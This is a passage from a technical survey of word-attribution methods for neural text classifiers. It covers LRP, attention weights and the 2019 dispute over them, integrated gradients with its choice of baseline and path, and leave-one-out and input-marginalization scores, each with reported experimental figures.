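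LRP is also closer to gradient times input than it seems. In a network with no biases whose only activation functions are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. For other networks, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which certain layers use a different rule on the backward pass. LRP in this form needs about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

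### Relevance in transformers

Transformers add two operations that the original LRP rules didn't cover. Attention multiplies weights by vectors, both of which depend on the words, and normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own size. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early versions of LRP for transformers, from 2022, applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward layers between them. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules designed for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses its efficient form, which modifies the gradients at the attention and normalisation layers.

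Later work has mostly tried to fill gaps in the method or make it easier to apply. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP leaves out the relevance of a token's position, which a transformer receives as an input alongside the token's identity. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) removes the need to write rules for each architecture by running LRP on the graph of elementary operations that the software already records to compute gradients. It processes each operation only after all the relevance from later operations has reached it.

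*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forwards instead. Each token's embedding starts as a separate component, and the model processes the components side by side, with attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from the normal run. At the end, each component has a share of the logit, and the shares add up to it exactly. The researchers tested the method on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had to complete factual statements or supply the right name in a sentence. Hiding the tokens that DePass scored highest lowered the probability of the correct answer considerably more than hiding those scored highest by gradient times input or by attention weights. When only the top-scored tokens remained, the methods were about equal.

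Conservation fixes the sum of the scores but allows endless ways of dividing it, so each of these methods depends on a chosen rule for the division. DePass divides a neuron's output among components according to a softmax of their inputs to that neuron. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so a word gets no credit for changing them. If "not" works partly by redirecting attention, that part of its effect is credited to other words.

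*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the disagreement between LRP and leave-one-out, which scores a word by how much the output changes when that word alone is removed. The disagreement makes an LRP score a poor guide to the effect of removing a word, but it doesn't by itself show that LRP is wrong. A word can deserve credit even when removing it changes nothing, as can happen with "dull" when "tedious" is also in the review.

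### Attention weights as scores

Many LSTM classifiers of the late 2010s had a single attention layer just before the final linear layer. The attention layer computes a raw score for each position *j* from the encoder's vector *h*ⱼ, then turns the scores into weights αⱼ with a softmax. It passes the weighted sum Σ αⱼ*h*ⱼ to the linear layer. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and need no extra computation, so researchers often displayed them as heat maps.

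These heat-maps leave out each token's polarity score, which Sun and Lu (2020) define in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* as *s*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ · *W*, where *W* holds the weights of the linear layer. The log-odds of such a model are Σ αⱼ*s*ⱼ, so a word's contribution is its attention weight times its polarity. A bland word with a weight of 0.6 and a polarity of 0.1 contributes 0.06. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a polarity of 3 contributes 0.6, ten times as much, yet the heat-map colours the first word more strongly. Attention weights also can't be negative, so, like a norm, they don't show whether a word raises or lowers the log-odds.

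In practice, attention often picks out sentiment words. Sun and Lu analyse the training of a simple model whose attention layer reads the embeddings directly. They find that words strongly tied to one class tend to end up with higher raw scores than neutral words, but this depends on a scaling factor in the attention formula. If the factor is too large, positive and negative words are likely to get raw scores of opposite sign, and one group then receives little attention.

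### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of a bidirectional LSTM. Replies to the paper focused on the two premises of its argument and on the meaning of "explanation".

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention agrees with other measures of word importance. They compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by leave-one-out and by what they call a gradient measure, which amounts to the absolute value of gradient times input, with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement with the gradient measure was about 0.39 on SST and 0.37 on IMDB, so the two rankings ordered roughly three pairs in ten differently. Agreement with leave-one-out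 was about 0.33 on SST and 0.30 on IMDB.

Neither comparison measure is a ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and the many unimportant words in a review could add noise to τ. But that noise should also have weakened the agreement between the gradient measure and leave-one-out, which was generally much higher than attention's agreement with either. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and the gradient measure rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on IMDB. In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept this part of the argument.

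Jain and Wallace argue that if two different sets of attention weights lead to the same output, neither can be called the reason for it. In one negative IMDB review, the model gave most of its attention to "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed that probability by 0.006. Across the datasets, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and the difference was often close to the maximum possible.

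Wiegreffe and Pinter object to Jain and Wallace's argument on several grounds. An average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens, and the classifier combines them into one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. A second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace changed the weights by hand, separately for each review, although in the real model a trained component computes them. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

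They therefore trained an adversarial model, using a loss function that rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. This largely succeeded. The adversary reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.815 on SST, compared with 0.831 for the original, and 0.905 on IMDB, compared with 0.902. Its attention was very different on both, with an average divergence of about 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69. The hand-made weights could diverge further for a given change in the predictions, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated a real effect.

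Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the adversary's weights were as informative as the original ones. They had a simple network process each word without its context and combine the words using weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
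| Original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for sentiment. On SST they gave only a tiny gain over equal weights, but attention hardly matters on that dataset, since making the LSTM's own weights equal lowered its F1 score only from 0.831 to 0.822.

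The last row can also be read as evidence against attention. Given the same attention weights, the adversary classified IMDB reviews as well as the original model did, but the simple network did badly. The adversary must therefore have used evidence from somewhere other than the words it weighted most heavily. The obvious explanation is that an LSTM's vector at one position contains information about the words around it, so a weight on "was" can let through evidence from "waste".

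Both sides' heat-maps assume that the weight at a word's position belongs to that word. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) has the best evidence on this. In models that predict review ratings or question topics, Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the predicted class stayed the same.

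They then removed items in order of importance until the prediction changed, since a good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight worked better than ranking by the weight itself. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The number of removals also depended heavily on how widely the encoder mixed words together. It was very high for recurrent encoders that read the whole text, lower for convolutional ones that combine only close neighbours, and far lower with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention weight worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

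Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. The other two papers fit this conclusion fairly well, apart from the disagreement over the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter say that Jain and Wallace's criticism doesn't rule out plausible explanations, and that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. Jain and Wallace's practical advice was therefore right for sentiment classifiers with a recurrent encoder, although their experiment with hand-made weights was the weakest support for it.

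### After the dispute

Researchers later moved from arguing about attention to combining it with other information. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, placed an attention layer on top of five kinds of encoder, including BERT, and used five datasets, including SST and IMDB. They deleted the top-ranked token and counted how often the prediction changed. With the attention formula used in the 2019 papers, it changed 8.4% of the time when tokens were ranked by attention weights, 8.2% when ranked by the gradients of those weights, and 11.7% when ranked by the product of the two. BERT had the lowest figures of the five encoders, as one would expect from the mixing of information between positions.

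To fix this, they scale each word's contribution by a learned score that ignores context. This raised the 11.7% to as much as 14.0% but lowered the 8.4% for attention weights alone. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes experiments in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two input texts but was unfaithful on tasks with one, such as sentiment classification.

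The 2019 experiments used one attention layer with one set of weights. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has a separate weight for each pair of positions. To get one score per word, the user has to pick a layer or average over many, and from the first layer onward, attention mixes information from different positions.

Recent studies of generative language models still find little connection between attention and influence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a particular word. Attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where information can flow from but not whether the model uses it. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*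 (2026) compares the effects of five kinds of inserted message on a struggling model, and the message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. That comparison covers only 36 matched cases, and both studies average over attention heads, which could hide a few heads that do track the outcome.

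## Integrated gradients and the choice of a neutral input

Integrated gradients gets around saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input, the baseline, to the real one. But every score then depends on the baseline, and text has several possible baselines that can produce noticeably different scores.

### Scores that add up

Let *F* be the model's output, *x* the real input and *x*′ the baseline. Each input is a long list of numbers, with the embeddings of all the tokens placed end to end. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the review. The score of dimension *i* is

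IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to that dimension along the line. Multiplying it by the change in that dimension gives the dimension's contribution to the change in the output.

The scores sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Over each tiny step along the line from *x*′ to *x*, the output changes by the sum of the changes due to each dimension, so adding up the steps gives the whole difference.

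*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) defines a token's score as the sum of the scores of its embedding's dimensions. The choice between a sum and a norm is debatable for plain gradients, but the sum is clearly justified for integrated gradients because the positive and negative dimension scores are parts of one total. A norm would discard the signs and break completeness.

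The earlier example with "dull" and "tedious" shows how the path helps. The evidence for "negative" is min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1), both inputs are 2, and the gradient at the review is zero. From a baseline of (0, 0), the evidence reaches 1 after a quarter of the path. The slope for each word is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so it averages ¼. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives each word a score of ½, the same as its Shapley value.

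Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at *m* equally spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂*F*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ

Because of completeness, any gap between the sum of the scores and *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) is approximation error. Liu and Avci use 50 points along the path, while *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tries 100 and 1,000. For BERT on SST-2, Enguehard found that going from 50 points to 250 reduced the gap from 0.304 to 0.055. The ranking of words hardly improved, since hiding the top 20% of words lowered the predicted probability by 0.345 with 50 points and by 0.352 with 250.

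Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, using a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. The model is based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Their measures of ranking quality barely changed beyond 50 points, while the approximation error kept falling until about 300. A few dozen points therefore seem enough to rank words, but getting the scores to add up requires several hundred.

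### What the baseline decides

Suppose a model computes *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, so that neither variable has any effect when the other is zero. For the input (2, 1), the output is 2.

The path from the baseline (0, 0) is (2α, α). The slope with respect to *x*₁ is the current value of *x*₂, which averages ½ along the path. Since *x*₁ changes by 2, it scores 1. The slope with respect to *x*₂ averages 1 and *x*₂ changes by 1, so *x*₂ also scores 1.

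From (1, 0), the path is (1 + α, α). The slope with respect to *x*₁ still averages ½, but *x*₁ now changes by only 1, so its score is 0.5. The slope with respect to *x*₂ averages 1.5, and *x*₂ also changes by 1, so its score is 1.5.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

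*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, notes that most networks have a baseline with an output near zero. Such a baseline lets the scores account for the whole prediction, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the inputs. All three baselines in the table have an output near zero and satisfy completeness, yet the share of the credit that *x*₁ receives ranges from half to none.

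The "near zero" criterion also needs adapting for sentiment classifiers. With a thousand image classes, a blank picture can have a probability near zero for each of them, but in a two-class model, a probability near zero for "positive" is a confident "negative". Liu and Avci say that the baseline should produce an uncertain prediction, which here means a probability of ½, or log-odds of zero. The criterion therefore suits a sentiment classifier only if *F* is the log-odds rather than a probability.

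### Candidates for a neutral text

The usual text baseline replaces every word with the same vector. Aghababaei and colleagues leave [CLS], [SEP] and any [PAD] unchanged, so those positions score zero.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros as the neutral input. This baseline is available for every model, and with it the method multiplies the embedding by an average gradient, which is a smoothed version of gradient times input. But zero has no special meaning in most embedding tables. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients highlighted no discernible pattern in a question-answering example. It speculates that the zero baseline caused this and calls the choice of a better one an open issue.

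A second possible neutral input is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. It lies in the middle of the word embeddings, but there may be no word near it. A third is the [UNK] token, which *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* lists with [MASK] as a model-specific option. [UNK] may carry some information of its own, since unknown words are typically rare.

Most of the argument has been about [PAD] and [MASK]. Enguehard assumes that training doesn't change the [PAD] embedding, and worries that it may therefore lie close to a particular word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also reject [PAD], but because training may have changed its embedding. These assumptions can't both hold for the same model, though either would be a reason for caution.

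A word's embedding can end up near that of the padding token. Liu and Avci trained a comment classifier with a penalty on the attribution scores of words for identity groups, to stop it from treating "gay" as evidence of a toxic comment. After training, the ten nearest neighbours of "gay" in the embedding table included the padding token.

The argument for [MASK] is that pre-training teaches the model to fill it with whatever word is missing. Its embedding should therefore favour no word over another. Enguehard presents this as an ideal and reports no distances, but Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the model's output on inputs made entirely of one token:

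| Input | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Several values exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities. If they are log-odds, the model gives a 100-token input of [PAD] a probability of 0.75 for one class and a 100-token input of [MASK] a probability of 0.52. At 25 tokens or more, [MASK] is much closer to neutral than [PAD]. At 10 tokens it is only somewhat closer, and at a single token neither is neutral. As in the product example, an output near zero doesn't guarantee that the attribution is split sensibly between the words.

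The main objection to a baseline made of [MASK] tokens is that [MASK] may never appear during fine-tuning, when the classifier learns sentiment from complete reviews. Nothing in that stage trains the model to keep treating [MASK] as neutral. Pre-training does use [MASK], but it hides only some of the words in a text, while the baseline hides all of them. It also teaches the model to treat [MASK] as a word to predict rather than as the absence of a word.

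Experiments conflict on whether [PAD] or [MASK] is the better baseline. Enguehard ran integrated gradients with each as the baseline, on three models and three sets of film reviews. He measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability when the 20% of words with the highest attribution scores are removed. [MASK] did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, the drop was 0.235 with [PAD] and 0.345 with [MASK], and on IMDB the drop with [MASK] was more than twice as large for every model. The comparison looks fair, because gradient times input, which uses no baseline, scored 0.092 for BERT on SST-2 in both the [PAD] and [MASK] experiments.

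Aghababaei and colleagues compared the zero vector, [MASK], [PAD] and the average embedding as neutral inputs on four collections of text, including sentences from IMDB. [MASK] did worst on comprehensiveness in all four. It also did worst on sufficiency (how much the prediction changes when only the top words are kept), at least when few words were kept. The other three were about equally good. The differences were small but statistically significant. They chose the zero vector, whose output was closest to zero at almost every length, while the outputs for [PAD] and the average embedding were high on long texts.

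Enguehard's models also included a RoBERTa, so the architecture can't explain the disagreement. The fine-tuning might explain it, since one model learned to classify film reviews and the other to rate agency. If so, a baseline that works for one classifier may not work for another, and users would need to measure the output at each candidate baseline for the model they want to explain. For BERT-style sentiment classifiers, Enguehard's results favour [MASK] over [PAD], but they don't compare [MASK] with the zero vector as a separate option.

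### A path through the vocabulary

Even with a good baseline, most points on the straight line match no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points can lead to poor scores. They replace the straight line with a path that stays close to real words, which they build as follows:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the word's embedding in the vocabulary and choose one as the anchor.
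2. Keep every dimension of the anchor that lies between the word's value and the baseline's.
3. Replace every other dimension with the word's own value, moved 1/*m* of the way towards the baseline, where *m* is the number of points.
4. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat the procedure starting from the anchor.

Suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), the anchor is at (3, 5), and *m* is 4. The anchor's first value is between 0 and 4, so it stays. Its second value is not between 0 and 2, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/4 = 1.5, which makes the next point (3, 1.5). One version of the method picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range.

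The adjustment makes every dimension move steadily towards the baseline, which Sanyal and Ren consider necessary for approximating the integral. Enguehard disputes this, citing a more general integral that allows a path to reverse direction. On that view, the path could consist of unaltered words.

With [PAD] as the baseline, the new path beat the straight line in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 to 0.292 with the better version of the new path. Human annotators who reviewed fifty sentences from each of two datasets also ranked the new highlights above those from the straight line, which is evidence of plausibility.

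One of Sanyal and Ren's own checks casts doubt on the explanation. They ran the method on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary. They divided the predicted class's probability after hiding the top words by its probability before, then averaged the logarithm of this ratio, so lower scores are better. On IMDB, the straight line scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the best version of the method −0.878. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore didn't require similar words. On Rotten Tomatoes, a third set of film reviews, about two-thirds of it didn't. Sanyal and Ren conclude that being near any word helps, but a path from "good" through randomly chosen words is unlikely to form a series of meaningful sentences.

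With this method, adding points also lengthens the path and increases the approximation error, whereas on a straight line it makes the sum more accurate. Sanyal and Ren instead insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points, which reduces the error, although these midpoints aren't words.

### One word at a time

Enguehard objects to moving all the words at once. When the method computes a gradient for "good" halfway along the line, the "not" before it is also halfway to the baseline, and the sentence may have lost its meaning. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. For each word, the baseline is the full review with only that word replaced by [MASK], and the path runs in a straight line from there to the original review. Once every word has a score, the method divides all the scores by a common norm.

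Completeness now holds separately for each word. Before the final division, a word's score equals the output on the review minus the output with that word replaced by [MASK]. This difference is the word's leave-one-out score. One forward pass on the original review and one more for each word give these scores exactly, without gradients. Sequential integrated gradients approximates the same scores with dozens of gradient computations per word. Enguehard's comparison doesn't include leave-one-out, so the good results are probably best read as support for that simpler method.

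Because of this equivalence, the sequential version gives "dull" and "tedious" scores of zero when they appear together, whereas ordinary integrated gradients gives each ½. The sequential scores also no longer divide up the prediction. For BERT on SST-2, their sum differed from the total by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for the ordinary method with the same number of points.

Running time grows with the length of the text. Enguehard needed about five days to compute word scores for BERT on 2,000 IMDB reviews, using a single graphics processor. Reducing the number of interpolation points per word from 50 to 10 lowered comprehensiveness on SST-2 from 0.392 to 0.373, which was still above the 0.352 that ordinary integrated gradients reached with 250 points.

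Aghababaei and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage with a zero baseline. The sequential version improved comprehensiveness only on texts of up to about ten tokens and did not improve sufficiency. On very short posts it took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary method.

### Staying close to the line

In Sanyal and Ren's path through words, each anchor depends on the one before, so the points can bunch together or drift away from both the word and the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu try to prevent this with a uniform version, which first places equally spaced points on the straight line. For each point, it looks for nearby vocabulary words, chooses one by either of Sanyal and Ren's rules, and adjusts the dimensions as before. It uses [MASK] as the baseline.

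Sinha Roy and Kundu report better results than both earlier methods on almost every measure. However, their SST-2 figures for ordinary integrated gradients are identical to those of Sanyal and Ren, who used [PAD]. The new method therefore differs from the ordinary one in both path and baseline, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Enguehard's experiments help to do so because they cover both baselines on the same dataset. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST-2.

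| Path | Baseline | DistilBERT | BERT | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | [PAD] | 0.251 | 0.235 | Enguehard |
| Straight line | [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.345 | Enguehard |
| Discretized | [PAD] | 0.310 | 0.292 | Enguehard |
| Discretized | [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.287 | Enguehard |
| Uniform discretized | [MASK] | 0.389 | 0.293 | Sinha Roy and Kundu |
| Sequential | [PAD] | 0.466 | 0.393 | Enguehard |
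| Sequential | [MASK] | 0.473 | 0.392 | Enguehard |

Changing the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] improves the straight line's scores more than switching to either path through words, so the straight line with [MASK] outperforms both. The comparison with the uniform version uses results from two papers, but their scores for the straight line with [PAD] agree to within 0.003, so the experiments are probably similar enough to compare. The sequential version scores almost the same with either token, perhaps because a single odd token does little harm in an otherwise intact sentence.

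These figures are biased toward methods that measure the effect of removing words, because comprehensiveness also scores a ranking by removing words.

The uniform version takes more computation than the other two because it has to search the vocabulary around every point on the line. Its approximation error is lower than that of Sanyal and Ren's method, with a median of 26% compared with 44% for BERT on SST-2. But Sanyal and Ren, following the original paper, treat an average error of 5% as the limit. At 26%, the scores only roughly satisfy completeness, the requirement that they add up to the right total, which is one of the main reasons to use integrated gradients.

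### A model that trains on absence

The objection to [MASK] is much weaker if [MASK] appears throughout the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that generates text and has about eight billion parameters. In training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens with [MASK], sometimes nearly all of them, and the model learns to restore the originals. Any position can be masked, so the model learns to work with both heavily masked and nearly complete text.

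Madsen and colleagues use the [MASK] embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients and call it a learned representation of "no information at this position". They contrast it with zero vectors and padding tokens, which ordinary next-word models never learned to treat as an absence of information. They also require that a faithful score predict the effect of changing the input, and that the change produce the kind of input the model was trained on.

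The training procedure is good evidence for part of the second condition, because it routinely replaces tokens with [MASK]. But the claim is that the model trained on states along the whole path. Training supplies either [MASK] or the real token at each position, never a vector 40% of the way between them, so only the ends of the path match the model's training inputs. The points between them are as far outside those inputs as they are for BERT.

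Evidence for the first condition is missing. The four interpretability measures all concern the model's internal concepts, such as whether it detects the right ones and how much of a prediction passes through them. None of them measures whether input token scores predict the effect of masking those tokens. The main support for the input scores is the argument from training, along with an illustration that shades a prompt's influential words darker. Steerling-8B also isn't a sentiment classifier, so the results don't show how a trained [MASK] baseline would affect scores on film reviews.

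A sentiment classifier could get the same benefit without a new kind of language model. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning. If a classifier learned from partly masked reviews, replacing a word with [MASK] would be a fairer way to test the word's importance, though integrated gradients would still pass through mixtures of the two embeddings.

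## Deleting and replacing single words

The most direct way to test whether a word matters to a classifier is to remove it and run the classifier again. This needs no gradients and works on any model that returns a probability. But different ways of removing a word can give it quite different scores.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest leave-one-out score is a difference in probability. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text and *f*(*x*₋ᵢ) is its probability without word *i*, the score is

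*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ)

A positive score means that the word supported the prediction. Kim and colleagues use the difference in log-odds instead, with logarithms to base 2:

*a*ᵢ = log₂[*f*(*x*) / (1 − *f*(*x*))] − log₂[*f*(*x*₋ᵢ) / (1 − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ))]

As with gradients, the choice between probability and log-odds affects the size of the scores but not the ranking of words within a review. A fall from 0.979 to 0.890 is 0.089 in probability and about 2.5 in log-odds, while the same fall in probability centred on 0.5 is about 0.5 in log-odds.

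Running the model again for every word takes little compute when a small classifier processes a film review. For large language models with long inputs, it can take far more compute than generating the answer did, so *AttriBoT* (2024) explores ways to approximate the scores.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from the input to recurrent networks trained on the Stanford treebank. They measured the change in the likelihood of the correct label rather than the predicted one, which makes negative scores useful for finding the causes of errors. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" made the correct, positive label more likely, as did erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network had evidently treated both words as negative even in these positive phrases.

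### Four kinds of removal

Papers use "removal" for at least four operations. The table applies them to "dull" in "a dull film".

| Operation | Text the classifier receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the word and close the gap | a film | What if the writer had left the word out? |
| Overwrite it with [PAD] or a vector of zeros | a [PAD] film | What if this position held an empty filler? |
| Overwrite it with [UNK] or [MASK] | a [MASK] film | What if the classifier knew that a word stood here, but not which one? |
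| Put another word in its place | a short film | What if the writer had chosen a different word? |

[PAD] is easy to confuse with a vector of zeros because its index is 0. The embedding at that index need not be all zeros, so the two can produce different scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) still replaces the words of a question with [PAD] when testing attributions for models that take images and text as input.

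In a transformer, the user can also leave the word in place and change the attention mask so that no other position attends to it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this because deleting a token would shift the positions of later tokens.

### The oddness of a damaged sentence

Kim and colleagues object that a leave-one-out score mixes the effect of losing the word's information with the effect of giving the classifier a strange sentence. The second effect could explain why overwriting a comma with [PAD] in "It's also, clearly, great fun" lowers the positive probability from 0.979 to 0.890. The damaged sentence is out-of-distribution, unlike anything in the training data. Neural networks tend to be less confident about such inputs, so unimportant tokens can look important.

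Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describe a more extreme case, a hypothetical classifier that treats every ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but rates "It's a ." as negative. Almost any word in a positive review would get a high score because removing it breaks the grammar, while hardly any word in a negative review would.

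Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this objection doesn't go far enough. With a fixed model, the replacement certainly caused the drop, but people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then scores each word by replacing it with [MASK]. Each score is the model's output for the word minus its output for a lone [MASK], which never appeared in the dictionary. The output for [MASK] depends largely on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. A change in that output would shift all the scores for a class by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but can make a word seem to count against the class instead of for it.

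Hase and colleagues compared ways of removing tokens by applying each to a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measuring the loss of accuracy. Replacing tokens with [MASK] and hiding them with the attention mask reduced accuracy least. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did. Words chosen by a language model regularly lowered it by over 10 points more than the best method, but that doesn't prove that they made the text odd. A language model that fills in half a review may well write the opposite opinion, and the classifier would then be right to change its prediction.

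Their remedy is to add a damaged copy of each training example, which keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of operation then made almost no difference. This is probably the best solution for someone still building a classifier, but it doesn't help an auditor, who has to explain the classifier already in use.

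*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) states that replacing a word with [MASK] introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. That is too strong as a general claim. [MASK] was among the least harmful options in the 2021 experiments, but Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it never appeared in their classifiers' sentiment training data.

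### Averaging over plausible words

Input marginalization, the method Kim and colleagues propose, replaces the word with every word that could plausibly stand there and averages the results:

*p*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ) = Σ_w *p*(*w* | *x*₋ᵢ) · *p*(*y* | *w*, *x*₋ᵢ)

The first factor is the likelihood of word *w* in that position, which a pre-trained BERT predicts after [MASK] replaces the original word. The second factor is the classifier's output with *w* filled in. The score is the log-odds for the original text minus the log-odds of this average.

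One candidate to replace the comma is "not", which would lower the positive probability to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so this candidate lowers the average by about 0.001. Another candidate, "a", leaves the probability at 0.977. The comma therefore scores close to zero, as most people would expect.

Running the classifier on all 30,522 entries of BERT's vocabulary for every position would be very slow. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ or less, which leaves 791 per position on average. The resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. Even a cut-off of 10⁻³, which leaves 33 candidates, gives a correlation of 0.993.

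"Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization" compares methods on SST-2 by replacing the highest-scoring tokens one after another with words drawn from BERT's guesses, up to 20% of the sentence, and plotting the predicted probability as it falls. A smaller area under this curve means the method found words the prediction depended on. Input marginalization had an area of 0.4972, compared with 0.5170 for replacing tokens with [UNK] and 0.5284 for replacing them with [PAD], which the paper calls zero erasure. It also gave neutral words an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for zero erasure.

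A word's score depends on the quality of the language model. With an ordinary BERT, "movie" scored 0.631 in one positive sentence. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to guess missing words in film reviews, the score for "movie" fell to 0.321.

Harbecke and Alt developed nearly the same method in the same year, using differences in probability. On SST-2, its scores correlated at only 0.52 with those from deleting the word and 0.47 with those from replacing it with [UNK]. The choice of operation changes the explanation, but a low correlation can't show which one is better.

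### The reply: predictable words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, point out a side effect of the averaging. The original word is usually among the candidates, and replacing a word with itself changes nothing. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of *q*, and the classifier's average output over the other candidates is *r*, the difference in probability is

(1 − *q*) · (*f*(*x*) − *r*)

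When BERT's predictions replace a word, the average drop in the classifier's probability, weighted by BERT's likelihoods, can never exceed 1 − *q*, where *q* is the likelihood BERT gives the original word. One SST sentence calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979, so replacing it can lower the probability by at most 0.021 on average, however much the classifier relies on it. Predictable words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of SST tokens and for 41% of those that people had marked as important, and it gave these correct guesses an average likelihood of 0.82.

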